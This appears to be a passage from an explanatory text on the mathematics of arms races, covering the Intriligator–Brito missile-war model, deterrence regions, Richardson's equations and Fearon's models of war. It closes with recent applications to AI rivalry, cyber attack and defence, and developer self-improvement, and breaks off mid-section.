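Let x and y now be the two sides' stocks of missiles, and let D₁ and D₂ be the casualties each side has suffered. Time runs in minutes instead of years, and neither side builds anything during the war. In the notation used here, the equations that Brito and Intriligator give are:

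dx/dt = −w₁x − f₂s₂w₂y

dy/dt = −w₂y − f₁s₁w₁x

dD₁/dt = v₂(1 − s₂)w₂y

dD₂/dt = v₁(1 − s₁)w₁x

The subscript shows which side is firing. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| w | Rate of fire: the fraction of its remaining missiles that a side launches each minute | Up to 0.06 |
| s | The share of those missiles that it aims at enemy missiles, with the rest going to cities | Anything from 0 to 1 |
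| f | Enemy missiles destroyed by each missile aimed at them | 0.6 |
| v | Casualties caused by each missile aimed at cities | 300,000 |

Suppose the second side has 200 missiles left, fires at the maximum rate and aims three-quarters of its shots at missiles. It launches 12 a minute. Nine target the first side's missiles and destroy 5.4 of them, while three target its cities and cause 900,000 casualties. The first side's stock also falls by the number of missiles it launches.

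Strategists call an attack on missiles counterforce and an attack on cities countervalue. Brito and Intriligator suggest that armed services tend to prefer whichever suits the weapons they already have. The US Air Force, with its bombers and land-based missiles, favoured counterforce, and the Navy, with its missiles on submarines, favoured countervalue.

Intriligator assumed that each side judges a war by the missiles remaining and the casualties suffered on both sides when it ends. Under this assumption, a side's best strategy is to fire only at enemy missiles first and only at cities later, and at any moment to fire either as fast as it can or not at all. Destroying a missile is worth most at the start, before the enemy has had time to launch it.

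In their 1974 paper, Brito and Intriligator added to the model the time a missile takes to arrive and the chance that it will hit an empty silo. If half of the enemy's silos are empty, a missile fired at a silo destroys half as many missiles on average. They proved that a side that attacks both missiles and cities still starts with missiles and switches to cities only once. If the enemy stops firing before the switch, its silos stop emptying, so the attacker keeps firing at missiles until it has targeted every silo.

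### What deterrence requires

To deter the second side, the first must still be able to cause unacceptable casualties after the second has struck it. We can work out in four steps how many missiles this takes.

1. The second side strikes first, fires at its maximum rate and aims only at missiles. The first side doesn't fire for τ minutes, so the second side's stock falls only through its own launches. By then it has launched the fraction 1 − e^(−w₂τ) of its missiles.

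2. Each of these destroys f₂ missiles. The first side therefore loses F₂y missiles, where F₂ = f₂(1 − e^(−w₂τ)) is the number destroyed in the first strike for each missile the attacker holds. The first side has x − F₂y left.

3. The first side replies against cities for T minutes. It launches the fraction 1 − e^(−w₁T) of its surviving missiles, and each causes v₁ casualties.

4. The total must reach the number of casualties that the second side finds unacceptable. Dividing that number by v₁(1 − e^(−w₁T)) gives R₁, the number of survivors the first side needs.

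The first side therefore deters the second if

x ≥ F₂y + R₁

To deter the second side, the first side needs enough missiles to absorb its rival's strike, a number proportional to the rival's stock, plus a fixed number for the reply. This minimum is a straight line on a graph of x, the first side's stock, against y, the second side's. The second side deters the first when y ≥ F₁x + R₂.

With the invented values and a delay of 30 minutes, the attacker launches 83 per cent of its missiles before the reply. Multiplying this by 0.6 gives F = 0.5, so a first strike destroys half a missile for each missile the attacker holds. If the reply also lasts 30 minutes, each surviving missile causes about 250,000 casualties on average, because some are never launched. A country that finds 25 million casualties unacceptable is therefore deterred by 100 survivors. Each side needs half as many missiles as its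 rival, plus 100:

x ≥ 0.5y + 100

y ≥ 0.5x + 100

If both sides hold the same number of missiles, each needs at least 200. With 200 each, a strike destroys 100 of the victim's missiles and leaves 100 for the reply.

The deterrence line is older than the Intriligator–Brito model. Waddell (1961), in *A Strategic Force Deterrence Model*, derived a line of the same form from a model that Dalimil Kybal of the Lockheed aircraft company had conceived. The derivation assumes that both sides know the quantities it uses, including how many casualties a government would find unacceptable, which nobody can measure. Waddell conceded that the line is a fuzzy band, but he thought the model was still useful unless the uncertainty amounted to almost complete ignorance.

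### What an attack requires

The attack condition uses the same first strike, but asks whether the reply would be mild enough for the attacker to accept. Suppose each side would tolerate up to 5 million casualties, the damage that 20 surviving missiles would cause. The second side can then attack if fewer than 20 of the first side's missiles would survive:

x − 0.5y < 20

The first side can attack if y − 0.5x is less than 20. With equal stocks, half of the victim's missiles survive an attack, so either side can attack if both hold fewer than 40.

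A government that expects a reply from 50 missiles, causing about 12.5 million casualties, faces more damage than it would tolerate but less than would reliably deter it. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, describe this as a grey area in which neither side is inclined to attack but neither is deterred. The grey area exists only because the model has separate thresholds for tolerable and unacceptable damage. If governments found any damage at all unacceptable, the two thresholds would be the same and there would be no grey area.

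### The regions

The number of missiles that would survive on each side determines which region a pair of stocks is in. The table gives one example from each region, leaving out regions that are the same as another with the two sides swapped.

| Missiles held by the first and second sides | Survivors if struck first | What each side can do |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 250 | 125 and 125 | Each deters the other |
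| 180 and 140 | 110 and 50 | The first deters the second; the second does not deter the first, which could attack only at a cost it would not tolerate |
| 200 and 50 | 175 and 0 | The first deters the second and could attack it |
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | Neither deters the other, and neither could attack at a tolerable cost |
| 50 and 20 | 40 and 0 | The first could attack but does not deter the second, which could attack only at a cost it would not tolerate |
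| 30 and 30 | 15 and 15 | Either could attack |

The mutual deterrence region is a wedge with its point at 200 missiles each, and it widens as both stocks grow. At the point, if one side adds a missile, the other must add one too to preserve mutual deterrence. Larger stocks can be more unequal. If one side has 1,000 missiles, mutual deterrence holds as long as the other has between 600 and 1,800.

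Inside the wedge, a side must build many more missiles to gain the ability to attack. If each side has 250, the first would need more than 460 before its strike would leave the rival with fewer than 20. The second side could cancel that effort by adding one missile for every two the first side built. Waddell likewise argued that supremacy in general is hard to keep because the stronger side must build several weapons for each one the weaker side builds. He therefore thought a race between two well-protected forces was futile.

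At the other end of the graph, the danger below 40 missiles each depends on an assumption about what an attack requires. The attack condition covers only the enemy's reply, so either side could attack even if neither had any missiles. Waddell's attacker must be able to destroy all the enemy's forces and still have enough missiles in reserve to threaten the enemy's cities. If the reserve is 100, a side needs twice its rival's stock plus 100 to attack, so two countries with 30 missiles each are unable to attack. The conclusion that low, equal stocks are dangerous is therefore much less secure than the conclusion that they do not deter.

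Kugler and Zagare report that Intriligator and Brito traced the United States and the Soviet Union through these regions. The two countries passed through a period when neither could deter the other, then one when only the stronger could, and reached mutual deterrence around 1974. No nuclear war broke out during that time. The United States may have held back because it was content with the world as it was, but Kugler and Zagare doubt that a similar explanation works for the Soviet Union, which did not attack China when China's nuclear force was small. They conclude that luck is the best explanation the model has left for the absence of war.

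This is a problem for anyone who uses the regions to predict wars, but the attack condition itself only identifies when a government could attack with losses it would tolerate, not whether it has anything to gain. Researchers dispute whether building up into the wedge makes peace more likely. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, found that mutual deterrence may be impossible under at least one set of alternative assumptions. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, replied that a model's results naturally depend on its assumptions.

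### Accuracy and multiple warheads

Whether the wedge exists depends on F, the number of enemy missiles a first strike destroys for each missile the attacker holds. If the two sides are equal, mutual deterrence starts when each has 100/(1 − F) missiles, and either side could attack when each has fewer than 20/(1 − F).

| Missiles destroyed per missile held | Mutual deterrence starts at | Either could attack below |
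|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 133 each | 27 each |
| 0.5 | 200 each | 40 each |
| 0.8 | 500 each | 100 each |
| 0.9 | 1,000 each | 200 each |
| 1 or more | No level | Any equal level |

Suppose F rises to 1.25. The two deterrence conditions become x ≥ 1.25y + 100 and y ≥ 1.25x + 100. Adding them gives x + y ≥ 1.25(x + y) + 200, which no pair of stocks can satisfy. One side can still deter the other if it is well ahead. With 600 missiles against 400, the first side would have 100 left after a strike by the second. The second would have none left after a strike by the first, so it could not deter one.

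More missiles can't solve this problem, because every missile that one side adds to survive an attack also threatens 1.25 of its rival's. F can exceed 1 only if missiles carry several warheads, since a single warhead can destroy at most one missile, however accurate it is. Each warhead must also have a high enough chance of destroying a silo. Three warheads with a 20 per cent chance each destroy only 0.6 missiles on average. In the example, F reaches 1.25 if each missile carries three warheads with a 50 per cent chance each, because the attacker launches 83 per cent of its missiles before the rival replies, and 0.83 × 3 × 0.5 is about 1.25.

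If the two sides have different weapons, a mutual deterrence region exists whenever F₁F₂ is less than 1. Suppose only the first side gets the better missiles, so that F₁ is 1.25 and F₂ is still 0.5. The product is 0.625, so the region still exists, but the point of the wedge moves from 200 missiles each to 400 for the first side and 600 for the second. The second side needs more missiles because it must absorb a more destructive strike, and the first side then needs more because its rival has more. Better weapons on one side therefore raise the stocks both sides need for mutual deterrence.

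A large stock gives some protection against improvements in weapons. Two sides with 250 missiles each keep mutual deterrence until F passes 0.6, and two with 1,000 each keep it until F passes 0.9. In the equations, this protection disappears at F = 1, however large the stock. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) similarly concludes that the growth of the American and Soviet stocks in the 1960s and 1970s gave some insurance against better weapons, and also that a race in quality can make a crisis less stable.

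Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, describes a similar change in a game between two states. As the advantage moves from defence to attack, the equilibrium switches from certain peace to certain war. Even while peace lasts, a greater advantage for the attacker leaves states worse off, because they must spend more on arms to deter each other. The rise from 200 to 1,000 missiles each in the table has the same cause.

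The sharp limit at F = 1 comes partly from the assumption that destruction is proportional to the number of missiles launched. Brito and Intriligator assume in their 1974 paper that each warhead goes to a separate silo, which is impossible once there are more warheads than silos. In the example with three warheads per missile, an attacker with the same number of missiles as its victim launches about 2.5 warheads for each silo. If half the silos receive two warheads and half receive three, and each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the missile in its silo, about 19 per cent of the missiles survive. If each side had about 530 missiles, the victim would then keep the 100 needed for deterrence.

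So mutual deterrence is still possible at F = 1.25 if we allow for several warheads hitting the same silo, but it requires far more missiles. If each warhead's chance of destroying a silo rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the number of missiles each side needs grows to about 4,200. Accuracy still matters more than numbers in this version, because a moderate improvement in accuracy can cancel a very large increase in missiles. Waddell had already listed damage that is not proportional to the attacking force among the extensions under way in 1961.

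### Faster replies and missile defences

A government can also lower F by replying sooner. With the three-warhead missiles, cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 reduces the share of its missiles that the attacker launches before the reply from 83 to 45 per cent. F falls from 1.25 to 0.68, and mutual deterrence becomes possible again at about 310 missiles each, even with the proportional assumption. But a government that replies within 10 minutes has little time to find out whether a warning is false, and the model leaves out wars that start by mistake.

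Long flight times help the victim too. If missiles take 20 minutes to arrive, a victim that replies after 30 minutes has been hit only by those launched in the first ten. The effect on F is the same as if the missiles arrived instantly and the victim replied after ten minutes. By the same reasoning, moving missiles closer to their targets makes a first strike more effective, even if the attacker adds no missiles.

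Defending cities raises the number of missiles needed for mutual deterrence, while defending missile silos lowers it. Suppose both sides hold 250 single-warhead missiles, F is 0.5, and the second side builds a shield that stops three-quarters of the missiles aimed at its cities. To deter the second side, the first now needs 400 missiles to survive an attack instead of 100, but only 125 would. Restoring mutual deterrence at the lowest possible stocks would require 600 missiles on the first side and 400 on the second. If both sides instead had shields over their silos that stopped half the attacking missiles, F would fall to 0.25 and the point of the wedge would move down to 133 missiles each.

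Kugler and Zagare explain opposition to strategic defences in similar terms. When one side protects itself effectively, its rival can no longer deter it by threatening to retaliate. If both do, neither can use the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent a large conventional war.

### Deterrence lines as reaction lines

The deterrence conditions tell each government how many missiles it needs for any stock its rival might hold. If a government wants exactly that number and closes a fixed fraction μ of the gap each year, then

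dx/dt = μ(F₂y + R₁ − x)

This is Richardson's equation with k = μF₂, α = μ and g = μR₁. Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the missile war in a paper he presented in 1971 and published in 1975. Beckmann and colleagues class the Intriligator–Brito model, like Richardson's, among those that usually lack explicit optimisation. That fits this building rule, under which a country builds towards a fixed target without weighing the cost. However, Intriligator did work out the best strategies for fighting the war.

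In the symmetric example, k/α is 0.5. If both governments close 20 per cent of the gap each year, k is 0.1, α is 0.2 and g is 20. The values of k and α are the same as in the first example of a Richardson race, where both budgets approached 100, but the grievance g is twice as large. The equilibrium is therefore 200 missiles each, which is the tip of the mutual deterrence wedge.

The model gives the coefficients a military meaning. The defence coefficient, k, depends on how well the rival's missiles destroy one's own, and the grievance, g, depends on how many surviving missiles are needed to retaliate. Neither has to involve hatred. A rival raises k by improving its missiles' accuracy and g by protecting its cities.

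Under this building rule, the condition αβ > kl becomes F₁F₂ < 1, which is also the condition for a mutual deterrence region to exist. A race between two governments that each want to deter the other therefore settles only if there are stocks at which both can succeed. With F at 1.25, k rises to 0.25 while α stays at 0.2, and the race runs away, with stocks eventually doubling every 14 years. The earlier distinction between arms race stability and strategic stability still holds, even though the two conditions are the same here.

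Even when the race settles, it does so at the edge of the mutual deterrence region, at 200 missiles each. Two countries that start with no missiles pass 40 each after a little over two years and reach 190 after thirty, but they never quite get to 200. Even if they did, an accident that destroyed a few missiles would put them outside the region until they rebuilt. If each aims for 120 surviving missiles instead of 100, they approach 240 each and enter the region after about 18 years. The extra margin of 20 surviving missiles requires 40 more missiles on each side.

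Cost makes the problem worse. Suppose both governments weigh the burden of arms as in the earlier quadratic loss, with c at 0.2. They settle at about 143 missiles each, of which only 71 would survive an attack. Each finds the last part of full deterrence too expensive, so both end up in the grey area.

The building rule also assumes that both sides want only to deter. A government that wants to be able to attack needs enough missiles to leave its rival with fewer than 20. In the symmetric example, the second side can attack only if y is greater than 2x − 40, so seeking that ability makes its reaction four times as strong as seeking deterrence would. If the first side seeks deterrence and the second seeks the ability to attack, k/α is 0.5 and l/β is 2, so αβ equals kl and the reaction lines are parallel. If both close 20 per cent of the gap each year, the first side eventually adds eight missiles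 a year and the second adds 16, indefinitely.

In these equations, the would-be attacker's grievance, or constant term, is 0.2 × (−40), or −8 a year, because it would accept the damage from a few surviving missiles. The government that wants only to deter has a constant term of +20. The signs would mislead anyone who used them to identify the would-be attacker, since in Richardson's terms it is contented and its potential victim is aggrieved.

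## Does a runaway race end in war, bankruptcy or peace?

Richardson's equations do not determine how a runaway race ends, because they include neither a decision to fight nor a budget that can run out. Predicting that it ends in war requires adding a rule about when governments attack, and different rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether arming is dangerous.

### Bankruptcy or war?

The mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio thought that endless arms costs looked more like bankruptcy than war. In a passage of *Arms and Insecurity* headed "Bankruptcy or War?", Richardson replied that he knew of no state that had gone bankrupt from an arms race. He also argued that the unspoken threats in a race strain diplomacy until "the outbreak of war is felt as a relief". Besides, x stood for threats minus cooperation, and military budgets measured threats only imperfectly, so an infinite x would mean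 boundless hostility rather than infinite spending.

Paul Diehl agrees that arms races have not bankrupted states, but he thinks neither bankruptcy nor war follows from the equations as Richardson wrote them. He finds the argument about relief the least convincing, because Richardson doesn't indicate when the strain would become too much or how that might vary between countries and leaders. He prefers the replies about threats and cooperation, especially the one about cooperation, because it allows for something that could restrain a race. This defends Richardson's definition well, but it doesn't fully answer Piaggio, because if x measures hostility, we still need to know how much hostility starts a war.

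Suppose war breaks out when the two sides' combined arms reach 500 units. The earlier runaway pair, with k = 0.6 and l = 0.5, reaches that total after about 15 years. The stable pair, which is heading for 490 and 210, also reaches it, after about 55 years. If the threshold were 1,000, only the runaway pair would go to war. So the claim that runaway races end in war and stable ones don't is true only if the threshold is above the combined level at which the stable race settles.

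### Speed and acceleration

Richardson distinguished the speed of a race, which is how much arms rise each year, from its acceleration, which is how much that yearly rise is growing. He considered accelerating races dangerous but thought a race whose yearly rises were shrinking might lead to a balance of power.

This distinction is closely related to his stability condition. If two matched sides have constant grievances and a combined total of T, then

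d²T/dt² = (k − α) dT/dt

While arms are rising, the race therefore accelerates if k is greater than α and slows down if k is smaller. If the sides are not matched, a race that will eventually settle can accelerate for a while. In the example that settles at 490 and 210, the first side adds 7 units a year at the start, about 10 a year after three years, and fewer after that. So a few years of acceleration don't prove that a race is a runaway. Diehl notes that later researchers have mostly measured speed, so they have hardly tested Richardson's claim that acceleration is what matters.

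Richardson also found that historians mentioned an arms race when explaining only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He suggested they might have missed some, since they did not usually study statistics and would not have looked for acceleration.

The count suggests that most wars start without an arms race, but it doesn't show that arms races are safe. Testing that would require counting how many races ended in war. Fearon reports that large statistical studies typically find only 20 to 30 races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War. Wallace claimed in 1979 that such races were very likely to end in war, but other researchers criticised his methods and choice of cases. Most researchers now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether races cause wars or are only a symptom of the hostility that causes them.

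### Arming toward peace

Intriligator and Brito argued in 1984 that an arms race can lead to peace and that disarmament can lead to war, depending on how many weapons each side has at the start and the end. Their argument uses the regions of the missile-war model. In the earlier example, each side needs 100 missiles plus half the number its rival has to deter that rival. A side can attack with tolerable losses if fewer than 20 of its rival's missiles would survive the attack.

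| Change | Missiles at the start | Missiles at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arm | 30 and 30 | 250 and 250 | Either could attack at the start; each deters the other at the end |
| Both arm | 100 and 100 | 200 and 110 | Neither could attack at the start; the first side could at the end |
| Both disarm | 250 and 250 | 30 and 30 | Each deters the other at the start; either could attack at the end |
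| Both disarm | 500 and 260 | 290 and 250 | The first side could attack at the start; each deters the other at the end |

If two countries build up evenly from 30 missiles each, they leave the attack region at 40 each, cross the grey area and reach mutual deterrence at 200 each. If they disarm evenly from 250 each, they cross the same regions in reverse.

The order of the cuts matters too. If the second side disarms first while its rival still holds 250 missiles, it becomes open to attack once it falls below 145. If both sides cut evenly, the danger begins only when both fall below 40.

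Intriligator and Brito concluded that the American and Soviet build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war. Kugler and Zagare report that Intriligator and Brito also argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could, under certain conditions, make nuclear war less likely. Both conclusions depend on countries getting through the dangerous regions to reach the safe one.

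### Other rules for attacking

Two years later, in the same journal, Mayer's *Arms Races and War Initiation* offered two sets of alternatives to the Intriligator–Brito model. These vary the conditions for attack and deterrence, and the nature of nuclear war. In most of the alternative models, an arms race is unlikely to produce a stable peace. Mayer accepted that near-complete disarmament is hazardous if security means being able to retaliate painfully. But he concluded that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not raise the chance of war and might well reduce it.

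In this example, the outcome depends heavily on the rule for attacking. The table applies three rules to equal stocks. The first is Intriligator and Brito's, the second is invented, and the third is Waddell's, with a reserve of 100 missiles.

| A government attacks if | 30 missiles each | 150 missiles each | 250 missiles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could tolerate the reply | Attack | No attack | No attack |
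| It expects war anyway, and striking first would save at least 25 million of its people | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| It could destroy all enemy missiles and still have 100 in reserve | No attack | No attack | No attack |

Under the invented rule, a government with 250 missiles can destroy 125 of its rival's missiles by striking first. Those missiles could otherwise cause about 31 million casualties, so the government attacks. With 150 missiles, a first strike would prevent only about 19 million casualties, so it waits.

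Low stocks are therefore dangerous if governments attack whenever they could tolerate the retaliation, even with nothing to gain. High stocks are safe if governments care only about retaliation, but dangerous if each government expects war and wants to limit the damage. Cutting from 250 missiles each to 150 doesn't lead to an attack under any of the three rules, but it ends mutual deterrence, so its risk under Intriligator and Brito's rule depends on how dangerous the grey area is.

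In their reply, Intriligator and Brito acknowledged that some of Mayer's variations swapped the regions of attack and deterrence, as the invented rule does for equal stocks, but claimed that all his results supported their main point. That is fair if the main point is only that a race can lead to either war or peace. But since changing the attack rule can swap the regions, the map is weak support for their conclusion that the superpowers' build-up made war less likely.

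Kugler and Zagare reject a more basic assumption, that the prospect of a destructive enough war deters any government. They argue that leaders weigh what they could gain by fighting against what they would lose by compromising, even when a war would be terrible. On this view, equally strong rivals may deter each other or go to war, and war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with or overtakes the dominant power. They report that about half of the recorded transitions between major powers led to a major war. Most of that evidence predates nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether nuclear deterrence is different.

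### Accidents, mistakes and crises

The regions depend on missile stocks and weapon quality, but wars can also begin with a false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that accidents cause wars only through the decisions they trigger, so preventing accidental war also means constraining what governments do when something goes wrong.

In the missile example, larger stocks give a government less reason to fire on a warning that may be false. A government with 250 missiles can wait to see whether the warning is real, because 125 would survive an attack and it needs only 100 to retaliate. With 150 missiles, it would have only 75 left, so it has more reason to fire immediately.

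But a small yearly risk is hard to detect. If the chance of an accidental war were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a two-thirds chance of 40 years without one. The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is therefore poor evidence that either side's missile stocks were safe.

Mutual deterrence can also fail when both sides have enough missiles for it, because governments can act on mistaken beliefs. Suppose both sides hold 250 missiles and a first strike destroys half a missile for each missile the attacker holds, but one government believes it destroys 0.95. That government expects only 12 or 13 enemy missiles to survive and thinks it could tolerate the retaliation. If it attacked, 125 would survive, and it would suffer ten times the casualties it expected.

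Mistaken beliefs about a rival's aims can be less dangerous. Fearon considers two states that each hold one unit of arms and don't know whether the other wants territory. If a unit costs half a state's resources for one period, and each period counts for 15 per cent less than the one before, even a state that wants only security will build another unit if it thinks there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that its rival wants territory. This calculation assumes that the odds of winning are proportional to arms. Two states that want only security may therefore both arm out of fear. In this version they spend money on a second unit each, then stop building and do not fight.

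In a crisis, each side must also decide how much risk to run. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* argues that the risk of nuclear escalation affects conventional arming in opposite ways. This risk makes a challenge more dangerous, so a defender may need fewer conventional arms to deter one. But it also makes a conventional war worse for the defender, who may need more arms to be willing to fight at all.

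### War to escape the race

The regions show what each side could do now, but a government may attack because it expects to be weaker later. If the first side has 200 missiles, it can attack until the second has 120. If the second has 50 and is adding 35 a year, the first will lose that ability in two years. It may prefer to fight before then if it expects its rival to become dangerous.

The cost of a race can also lead Fearon's evenly matched states to fight at the outset. In one of his examples, both states start unarmed, and a unit of arms costs half of a state's resources for one period. A victor gains the equivalent of 80 per cent of its own resources in every later period, and each period counts for 10 per cent less than the one before.

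If the odds of winning are proportional to arms, the states can safely stop at three units each. Averaged over all periods, with later ones counting less, this leaves each with about 86.5 per cent of its resources. An immediate war at even odds would be worth 86 per cent, so they narrowly prefer the race. If the odds depend on the square of each side's arms, a small lead gives a bigger advantage, and they cannot safely stop until they have six units each. That race would leave each with only 77 per cent, so they fight immediately. If they had started with four or five units each, they would already have paid most of the cost and would have continued to six.

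This gives a more precise reason for Richardson's suggestion that war could come as a relief. It also reverses the role of fatigue. In Richardson's equations, a greater burden of arms slows the build-up, but in Fearon's model it makes war more attractive, because a victor no longer has to pay for deterrence. When Fearon adds upkeep, a small amount makes the race longer and a large amount can leave no stable level of arms. With proportional odds and the other figures unchanged, his condition implies that no equal level of arms is stable once upkeep per unit of arms exceeds about 1.5 per cent of a state's resources. He makes a related argument about crises in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013), where both sides become more willing to risk war because victory would reduce their defence burden for a long time, perhaps permanently.

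Unequal aims can also lead to war. If one state wants territory and the other wants only security, neither can be sure whether the other will build, and the greedy state attacks if it gets ahead. In one of Fearon's five numerical cases, the chance of war is about 1.5 per cent at the start but rises to 46 per cent if both states build a unit. In the other four, the chance after both build is between about 2 and 11 per cent. The danger rises because a better-armed security seeker is more willing to risk not building. When these races end peacefully, the security seeker has at least as many arms as its rival and usually more, so an observer who judged aims by the size of arsenals would often mistake the security seeker for the greedy state.

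A war to escape the race need not be the worst outcome. In the model that Trager developed with Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, states are worse off when attackers have a moderate advantage than when they have a large one. With a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter, smaller and less damaging. This result would be hard to apply to a missile war with tens of millions of casualties.

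Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, studied states that use arms as leverage in disputes as well as for deterrence and conquest. These states can reduce the cost of a race by agreeing to limit their military competition, but the possibility of attack limits how far they can go. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* similarly finds that a lasting peace without arms is rare, even when states coordinate on the best outcome available to them.

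### Which endings come from the equations?

Peace is the only one of the three endings that Richardson's equations can produce on their own. It can happen because an unstable pair of rivals starts below the dividing line or, in his version with submission, because one side gives way.

Bankruptcy requires a limit on resources and governments that ignore it, since the race otherwise levels off.

To predict war, an arms race model needs a rule for when governments attack. Richardson suggested that accelerating races are the dangerous ones, which implies that rising budgets would give some warning. Under Fearon's rule, however, governments may attack because they foresee an expensive race, before their budgets accelerate.

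## Who has used equations of this kind for AI, and what did they assume?

Few published models of AI rivalry build explicitly on Richardson's equations, and the most developed one uses illustrative numbers instead of data. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a race between an attacker and a defender who both use AI and derive a line that separates races the defender contains from those that run away. Other recent models of whether rivals would race or hold back start instead from what each side would choose.

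SETA's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024), a book on the rivalry between the United States and China, applies what it calls the action-reaction model and discusses the magnitude, timing and awareness of reactions. Magnitude is close to what Richardson's defence coefficients measure, and timing is close to the delays in later versions of his equations. The book also compares the two countries' data, computing hardware, talent, research, patents and investment. Any of these could serve as x in an AI race, though they need not rise or fall together.

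### Attack against prevention

Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board wrote a monograph, expressing their own views, on AI agents, which take actions such as making payments. If many financial firms rely on the same underlying AI model, one attack could harm all of them at once. In the last chapter, they model how the attacker's capability and the defender's protection change over time. They cite Richardson and the Intriligator–Brito model as direct ancestors and call their equations "structurally of that family".

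Let a be the attacker's capability and P the defender's stock of prevention. Prevention means removing opportunities for irreversible harm, for example by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool. In slightly changed notation, the equations are:

da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = p − ξa

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Growth rate of the attacker's capability if there is no prevention | 0.5 |
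| δ | Rate at which that capability decays | 0.1 |
| θ | How strongly each unit of prevention slows the attacker's growth | 1 |
| p | Prevention the defender adds per unit of time | 0.3 |
| ξ | Prevention that each unit of attacker capability undoes per unit of time, by opening new opportunities for harm | 0.5 |

Nagaraj and Lee do not fit any of these values to data. They say the growth rate of AI attack capability determines which side of every threshold a system is on, but they leave estimating it as an open problem.

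Neither side changes when the attacker's capability a is p/ξ, or 0.6, and the defender's prevention P is ln(μ/δ)/θ, or about 1.61. This equilibrium is unstable. If a is slightly above 0.6, the attacker wears down prevention, which lets the attacker grow faster and wear down more. If a is slightly below, prevention accumulates and the attacker's capability shrinks.

The dividing line passes through the equilibrium. Nagaraj and Lee plot it from simulations, but it also has an exact formula, because p·ln a − ξa + (μ/θ)e^(−θP) + δP stays constant along any path. With their values, the line passes through these points:

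| Prevention at the start | Attacker capability above which the race runs away |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 1.61 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.08 |

The outcome depends on the starting point as well as on p/ξ, the ratio that Nagaraj and Lee present as controlling it. A defender who starts with 3 units of prevention contains an attacker who starts with a capability of 1.0, while a defender who starts with 1 unit cannot contain an attacker who starts at 0.5. In a contained race, the attacker's capability falls toward zero. In a runaway race, prevention runs out, and the attacker's capability then grows exponentially.

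In these equations, a rise on one side pulls the other down, whereas in Richardson's it pushes the other up. The difference disappears if we track the shortfall in prevention instead of the amount of prevention. More attacker capability then means a larger shortfall, which makes capability grow faster. Near the equilibrium, this is Richardson's pair with defence coefficients of 0.06 and 0.5 and no fatigue on either side. Without fatigue, the pair is unstable however weak the reactions are, so the runaway region comes from the form of the equations, not from measurements of AI. For a race like this to settle, the attacker's growth would have to slow as its capability rose, and prevention would have to wear out over time.

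The defender also adds prevention at the same rate p however dangerous the attacker becomes, whereas Richardson's governments would respond to a rival's build-up. Suppose the defender adds 0.3 plus another 0.25 for each unit of attacker capability. This makes up for half of what the attacker undoes, so the attacker's equilibrium capability doubles to 1.2. If the defender adds at least 0.5 for each unit of attacker capability, prevention always grows and no race runs away.

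The chapter's main policy argument is that prevention becomes more attractive relative to detection as attackers improve faster, because detection has to keep pace with their capability. In its numerical example, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the total discounted cost of detection is 5 if attacker capability is constant, 10 if it grows at 5 per cent and 50 if it grows at 9 per cent. Deleting a dangerous tool has a one-time cost of 2. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the two serve different purposes, since detection limits reversible harm and deletion rules out irreversible harm. Detection exceeds the example's budget of 8 once growth passes 3.75 per cent, but a budget of 10 would cover growth of 5 per cent, contrary to their claim that no finite budget is enough above 3.75 per cent.

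Many dangers don't depend on a single tool that the defender could remove, so the defender has to build up prevention gradually. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the cost advantage of gradual prevention over detection grows without limit only if ξ is zero, meaning that a more capable attacker finds no new opportunities for harm. But if ξ is zero, prevention never erodes and every race ends in containment. Their strongest argument for gradual prevention therefore doesn't apply to the runaway races they warn about.

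### Developers that speed each other up

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses equations with the same form as Richardson's for many nations, but to describe the spread of knowledge instead of fear. AI developers use their own systems to do research, so an improvement can lead to further improvements. The improvement can also help competitors, who observe it, reuse the software or hire the people involved. Each variable is a small departure from one developer's existing level of research capability. A departure shrinks because research at the frontier is hard, and grows through the developer's own earlier gains and those of its competitors. The gains arrive after delays, which affect how fast a departure grows but not whether it grows.

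As an invented example, suppose there are two developers, and for each unit of gain that either loses to the difficulty of research, it recovers 0.7 units from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. A developer alone would recover less than it lost, so its gains would die out, but with both present each recovers 1.1 units for every unit lost, so their gains keep growing. In Richardson's notation, each has a fatigue coefficient of 0.3 and a defence coefficient of 0.4, so kl is 0.16 and exceeds αβ, which is 0.09. The paper concludes more generally that a network of developers can have self-sustaining growth even if none of them could sustain it alone.

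Two friendly developers who shared everything would have especially high coefficients. Evidence that each developer's progress speeds up the other's therefore does not show that they are racing, because copying would produce the same pattern. The equations are also a local approximation, so they show whether a small gain starts to spread but not how far.

### A cyber race that settles

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies an attacker and a defender who choose how much to invest in AI. The attacker's investment makes a breach more likely and also makes the defender's existing tools less effective. Let x be the defender's investment and y the attacker's. Each side moves toward its best level given the other's:

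dx/dt = x̂(y) − x

dy/dt = ŷ(x) − y

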